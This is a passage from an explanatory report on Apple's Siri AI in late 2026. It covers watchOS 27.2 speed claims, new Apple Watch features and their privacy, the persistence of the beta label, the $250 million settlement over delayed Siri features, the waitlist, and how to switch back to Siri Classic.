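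### The evidence for faster replies

On the day of the release, Levytam reported faster replies. Chawake (2026) also described the assistant as faster a day later, in *watchOS 27.2 makes Siri AI faster and smarter on Apple Watch*. These reports are good evidence that Apple meant to improve Siri's speed, but they came too soon after the release to show much about everyday use. Apple does not appear to have explained which requests became faster or why.

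Apple could have made replies faster by improving the connection between the watch and the phone, letting the watch handle more simple requests itself, or making the phone's software start work sooner. Changes on Apple's servers could also help, though they might speed up Siri AI on other devices too. Faster replies appear in coverage of the watch update but not of the iPhone or Mac updates, so a change specific to the watch seems most likely.

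"Faster" could also describe very different improvements. Cutting a typical reply from three seconds to two would be pleasant, but it would not help someone whose timer occasionally starts 30 seconds late. That problem might not be obvious from an average. If 19 timers started after two seconds and one after 30, the average would be 3.4 seconds.

A useful test would therefore repeat the same requests many times and report the slowest results as well as the typical ones. It should include a timer request, a personal question and a general question, because these may be processed in different places. It should also name the watch and phone models, since a new watch paired with an old phone might be slower than the reverse. Comparing a watch on 27.0 with one on 27.2, both paired with phones running iOS 27.2, would help isolate the effect of the watch update.

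Without such a test, we can say only that Apple has responded to part of the September criticism. The 27.2 update addresses slow replies, which were Hall's main complaint. Coverage of the update does not mention fixes for the failed alarms and reminders. Hall's experience with the eighth test version suggests that Apple may have fixed those before the public release. The owner of the Ultra 2 has more reason to wonder whether they were fixed, because the fix Hall received had not reached that watch. MacRumors described the next update, watchOS 27.2.1, as containing security fixes, so it probably did little for Siri's speed.

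### What the newest watches may add

The Series 12 and Ultra 4 have a new S11 chip, which Cult of Mac called the first real leap in Apple Watch performance in five years. The Series 9, 10 and 11 all used closely related chips. Siri AI also runs on the Series 9, so Cult of Mac overstated the S11's role when it credited the chip with making Apple Intelligence possible on the wrist. The S11 may make Siri AI faster, but the benefit could be small for requests handled mostly on the phone or a server.

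The chip matters more for two features that Apple had not yet released on 28 October, when *Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4 adding two new features soon* (Christoffel, 2026) described them. Live Rewind shows the last 15 seconds of a conversation as text when the user presses the Digital Crown twice. Siri Recap takes notes on conversations during the day and writes short summaries. Both are opt-in, will launch in English and will not be available in the EU at first.

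Apple has said more about where these features process data than about where ordinary Siri AI requests on the watch are processed. An isolated part of the S11 chip first processes the sound and immediately deletes it. For Siri Recap, Apple says models on Private Cloud Compute then summarise the conversation and format the result. Neither feature keeps an audio recording or identifies who is speaking.

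Other people's privacy is still a concern, because a summary can include what a friend said even if it omits the friend's name. Live Rewind plays a sound and shows an animation so that people nearby know it is on. Apple's September announcement mentions no similar signal for Siri Recap, which can take notes for much longer. It says only that users can decide when and where the feature runs, so other people may have to rely on the wearer to tell them it is on.

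## The beta label on Siri AI

Siri AI is still in beta after the 27.2 updates, meaning Apple offers it to the public but does not yet call it finished. The label matters more than usual because Apple first promised many of its features in June 2024, advertised them before they were ready, and later agreed to pay $250 million to settle a lawsuit over the delay.

### A beta feature in a finished system

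Apple also uses the word "beta" for test versions of a whole operating system. In July, the technology site Gizmodo explained how to install the iOS 27 public beta by enrolling in Apple's testing programme and choosing the beta in the phone's update settings. Gizmodo encouraged readers to back up their phones first. A fault in a test system can affect anything on the phone, including calls and photos.

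In the Apple developer forum thread *Siri ai not working*, the user Chdy complained that Siri AI would not run even after the wait for access was over. An Apple engineer replied that testers should expect some bugs and pointed to the published list of known issues.

A beta feature is part of a system that Apple considers ready for everyone, so someone with iOS 27.2 may never have joined a testing programme or thought to make a backup. The risk is usually smaller than with a beta operating system, since the phone still makes calls if Siri AI fails. But Siri AI can act in other apps, so a mistake could send a text to the wrong person.

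During the summer, testers dealt with both kinds of beta. Gizmodo readers who installed the test system still had the old Siri and had to join a separate waitlist for the new one.

### The label from May to December

Bloomberg's Mark Gurman first reported the label in May. According to MacRumors' *iOS 27's Biggest New Feature Has 'Beta' Label* (2026), Gurman said that Apple labeled the new Siri a beta in internal versions of iOS 27 and might keep the label in the public release. AppleInsider reported that an internal version also had a switch for turning the new Siri off.

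On 8 June, Apple confirmed that Siri AI would reach users "as a beta later this year". The label was already in the first test version. A tester in the forum thread *iOS 27 Beta 1* reported that after they opted in, the settings changed to "Siri (Beta)".

Apple used the word "beta" less consistently in September. On 9 September, it confirmed that Siri AI would still be a beta at the public launch, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026). But the iOS 27 release notes that 9to5Mac reproduced the same day omit the word and describe the new Siri only as "rolling out to users". Apple (2026) also left "beta" out of the headline and opening of its launch-day announcement.

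The 27.2 updates followed the same pattern. None of the five Siri AI entries in Apple's notes for the Mac announces an end to the beta, and Apple's headline that day was about the new languages. The settings give clearer evidence that the beta continued. In *Siri Classic brings old things back to life*, published on 2 November, Fleishman (2026) told readers who wanted the new assistant back to choose "Siri AI (Beta)" and re-enrol in the beta. He also described the Excluded Apps setting, which arrived in 27.2, so his instructions apply to the updated software.

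Apple's support page also uses the beta label. The Japanese blog 男子ハック reported in *Siri AIの順番待ちリスト、原則廃止に。需要が集中したときのみ適用* (9 November 2026) that Apple had revised its instructions for getting Siri AI about a week after the 27.2 release. The button in those instructions was still "Try Siri AI (Beta)". Since Apple had just edited the page, it probably kept "Beta" on purpose.

Siri AI kept its beta label in 27.2. The evidence that the label was still there in December is less direct, but there seem to be no reports that Apple has removed it, and the press would almost certainly have noticed. Levytam's list of the main changes in the second test version of iOS 27.3 does not include an end to the beta either. Apple does not appear to have said when it will remove the label, or how well Siri AI must work first.

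Apple could take a long time to remove the beta label. The original Siri launched as a beta with the iPhone 4S in 2011, and Apple kept the label until iOS 7 in 2013, according to iClarified (2026). This is only one precedent, but it suggests that keeping the label for six weeks, or even through several updates, is not a sign of unusual trouble.

### The 2024 promise and the settlement

Apple previewed a more personal Siri at its developer conference in June 2024. It was supposed to use information on the user's device, understand what was on the screen and take hundreds of new actions in apps. Siri AI now offers the same three kinds of ability.

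Apple advertised the new Siri when the iPhone 16 went on sale that September. Some of the advertisements starred the actress Bella Ramsey and showed features that users could not get, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple agrees $250m settlement over Siri class action lawsuit*. In March 2025 Apple postponed the features and withdrew the advertisements, which had run for several months. iClarified attributes the delay to performance problems that engineers kept finding in tests.

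TidBITS (2025), a long-running Apple newsletter, was neither surprised nor bothered, however. Its writer had never been willing to trust the promised features before seeing them work, and doubted that most people would use them after years of disappointment with Siri.

In a California class action, iPhone owners accused Apple of false advertising and unfair competition. Hits 96.5 Orlando's *Apple agrees to $250M settlement in Siri class action suit* quotes the claim that Apple had promoted AI capabilities that "did not exist at the time" and would not exist for at least two more years. Siri AI reached the public 18 months after Apple announced the delay and 27 months after the first preview.

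Apple agreed to the settlement in May 2026. It said it settled "to stay focused on doing what we do best", according to Cult of Mac's *Apple settlement will pay out $250 million over delayed Siri AI*. The settlement ended the case without a verdict on whether the advertisements misled anyone.

The settlement covers people in the United States who bought any iPhone 16, or certain iPhone 15 models, between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. Fortune (2026) reported a payment of $25 per device, rising to as much as $95 if few people claimed. Tom's Guide put the number of eligible users at up to 36 million. If 36 million people had each claimed $25 for one phone, the total would have been $900 million, so the fund could pay $25 per device only if most people did not claim.

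Most eligible users apparently have not filed a claim. Lake (2026) reports in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* that the claimants' lawyers expected in November to pay at least $61 per iPhone, unless claims rose sharply. At that rate, the $250 million settlement would cover about 4.1 million phones, or roughly one for every nine eligible users, and legal fees will reduce that number further. The deadline for claims is 21 December, and payments will not begin before 2027.

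In *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, Tsai (2026) thought $25 was little consolation for someone who had bought an $800 phone because of features that never arrived. But he wasn't sure what would be fair. A longer return period would not help much, because by then many buyers would no longer have their old phone.

Apple still faces a separate class action over Siri after the settlement. South Korea's National Pension Service leads the case and argues that the AI delays cost investors billions in stock market losses. In May, Apple was trying to have the case dismissed.

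### The waitlist

For the first seven weeks, many people who wanted Siri AI had to wait for it. MacRumors' *Siri AI Will Have a Waitlist When iOS 27 Launches* (2026) reported that a member of the site's forums had found signs of a public waitlist in the seventh test version of iOS 27. Apple could adjust the estimated wait from its servers as demand and capacity changed, and would notify users when their turn came.

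A week after the launch, *Why is there a waitlist for Siri AI in iOS 27?* (Wankhede, 2026) said the waitlist was slowing the rollout. The waitlist was most likely meant to keep demand on Apple's servers manageable. However, eWeek's *Apple's AI-Powered Siri Could Launch With a Waitlist in iOS 27* had noted in August that Apple had given no reason, and that a waitlist did not prove a shortage of computing capacity.

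Apple also launched the first Apple Intelligence features, in iOS 18.1 and 18.2, as betas with waitlists, according to iDrop News' *You May Need to Wait in Line for iOS 27’s New Siri*. Some users got the first group of features within minutes, but many waited days or weeks for the image generator.

In early November, Apple changed its support page to say that it would use the Siri AI waitlist only when demand is high. At other times, the download starts automatically once the user opts in. AppleInsider tried it on 6 November and got access immediately (*Siri AI waitlist is (mostly) a thing of the past*, 2026).

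Apple mostly ended the waitlist about a week after 27.2 opened Siri AI to speakers of five more languages, when demand should have been rising. Apple was probably confident, then, that it had enough server capacity. The beta label stayed, so Siri AI is probably still a beta for some reason other than limited capacity.

### Returning to Siri Classic

Users have to opt in to Siri AI after installing iOS 27. According to iDrop News' *Siri Finally Grows Up*, users in the June test stayed on Siri Classic, the old assistant, until they opted in and got through the waitlist. The button on Apple's support page shows that users still had to opt in after 27.2.

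People who change their minds can go back, though the setting is in an unexpected place. Fleishman gives these steps for the iPhone:

1. Open Settings and go to Screen Time > Content & Privacy Restrictions > Siri.
2. Open the Siri menu and choose Siri Classic.
3. To return to the new assistant later, choose Siri AI (Beta) in the same menu, then re-enrol under Settings > Siri.

On a Mac, the menu is under System Settings > Screen Time > Content & Privacy > Siri. Fleishman found Siri Classic almost identical to the Siri in last year's systems, and perhaps exactly the same.

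Fleishman notes that Apple does not advertise this choice and that it isn't on the main Siri page in Settings. He calls it a half measure compared with a true off switch for Apple Intelligence. The same Screen Time page has separate controls for writing help, image creation and ChatGPT, while the switches for summaries of messages, emails and notifications are elsewhere.

Some users also avoided Siri AI by setting Siri to a language that the new assistant did not support. The 27.2 updates made this harder. For example, an English speaker who knows some French can no longer rely on switching Siri to French.

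### Warnings about mistakes

Apple's notes for iOS 27 include general cautions that features may vary by region and iPhone model, that usage limits may apply to some Apple Intelligence features, and that updates may affect performance or battery life. Unlike the notes for testers, they do not list Siri AI's known faults. They also do not include a warning that Siri AI may give a wrong answer or misunderstand a request, though Apple may give one elsewhere, for example during setup.

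Without more detail, "beta" is a vague warning. It gives users a reason to be careful, but they can't tell from it which is more likely to go wrong, a request to set an alarm or a question about an old email. The label also did not change with 27.2, so it doesn't show whether the update helped.

### Fair warning or an excuse

Before Apple announced Siri AI, MacRumors wrote that customers would know from the beta label that the new Siri was essentially unfinished. That warning is useful, especially because users see "beta" on the button they press to get the new assistant and can go back to the old one. If Apple had replaced Siri on every supported phone without asking, the label would have helped much less, because people would have learned about the problems only after losing the version that worked for them.

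Critics see the label as a way for Apple to protect itself. PhoneArena's *Apple is reportedly slipping a quiet warning into your iPhone about Siri* argued in May that the label gave Apple "a graceful out" if the assistant failed, and called the switch for leaving the beta a customer service script written in advance. The Next Web's *Apple’s Siri app in iOS 27 will auto-delete your chats* objected that Siri would be two years late and might still arrive unfinished. Both articles were predicting how Apple would use the label, based on reports about an unreleased product. Their criticism would be stronger if Apple had since answered complaints about Siri AI by saying it was a beta.

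It is fair to complain that Siri AI is late, but that is a poor reason to drop the beta label. If Siri AI still makes too many mistakes after two extra years of work, removing the label would only hide that from users. Apple could have delayed the release further, but then people who are happy to use an imperfect assistant would have had to wait too.

The critics have a better case on advertising. Someone deciding whether to buy an iPhone is more likely to see a headline than a button in Settings. Apple opens its launch announcement by calling Siri AI "more intelligent, knowledgeable, and capable", without mentioning that it is a beta. A buyer who reads no further might not learn this until after paying for the phone. Apple could easily prevent that by using the word "beta" wherever it promotes the assistant.

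Even so, Apple's advertising in 2024 was worse, because it promoted features that were not available in any form. A beta label could not have fixed that. Apple Intelligence was already labeled a beta when iOS 18.1 came out in October 2024, and Apple still had to settle the lawsuit over the missing Siri features.
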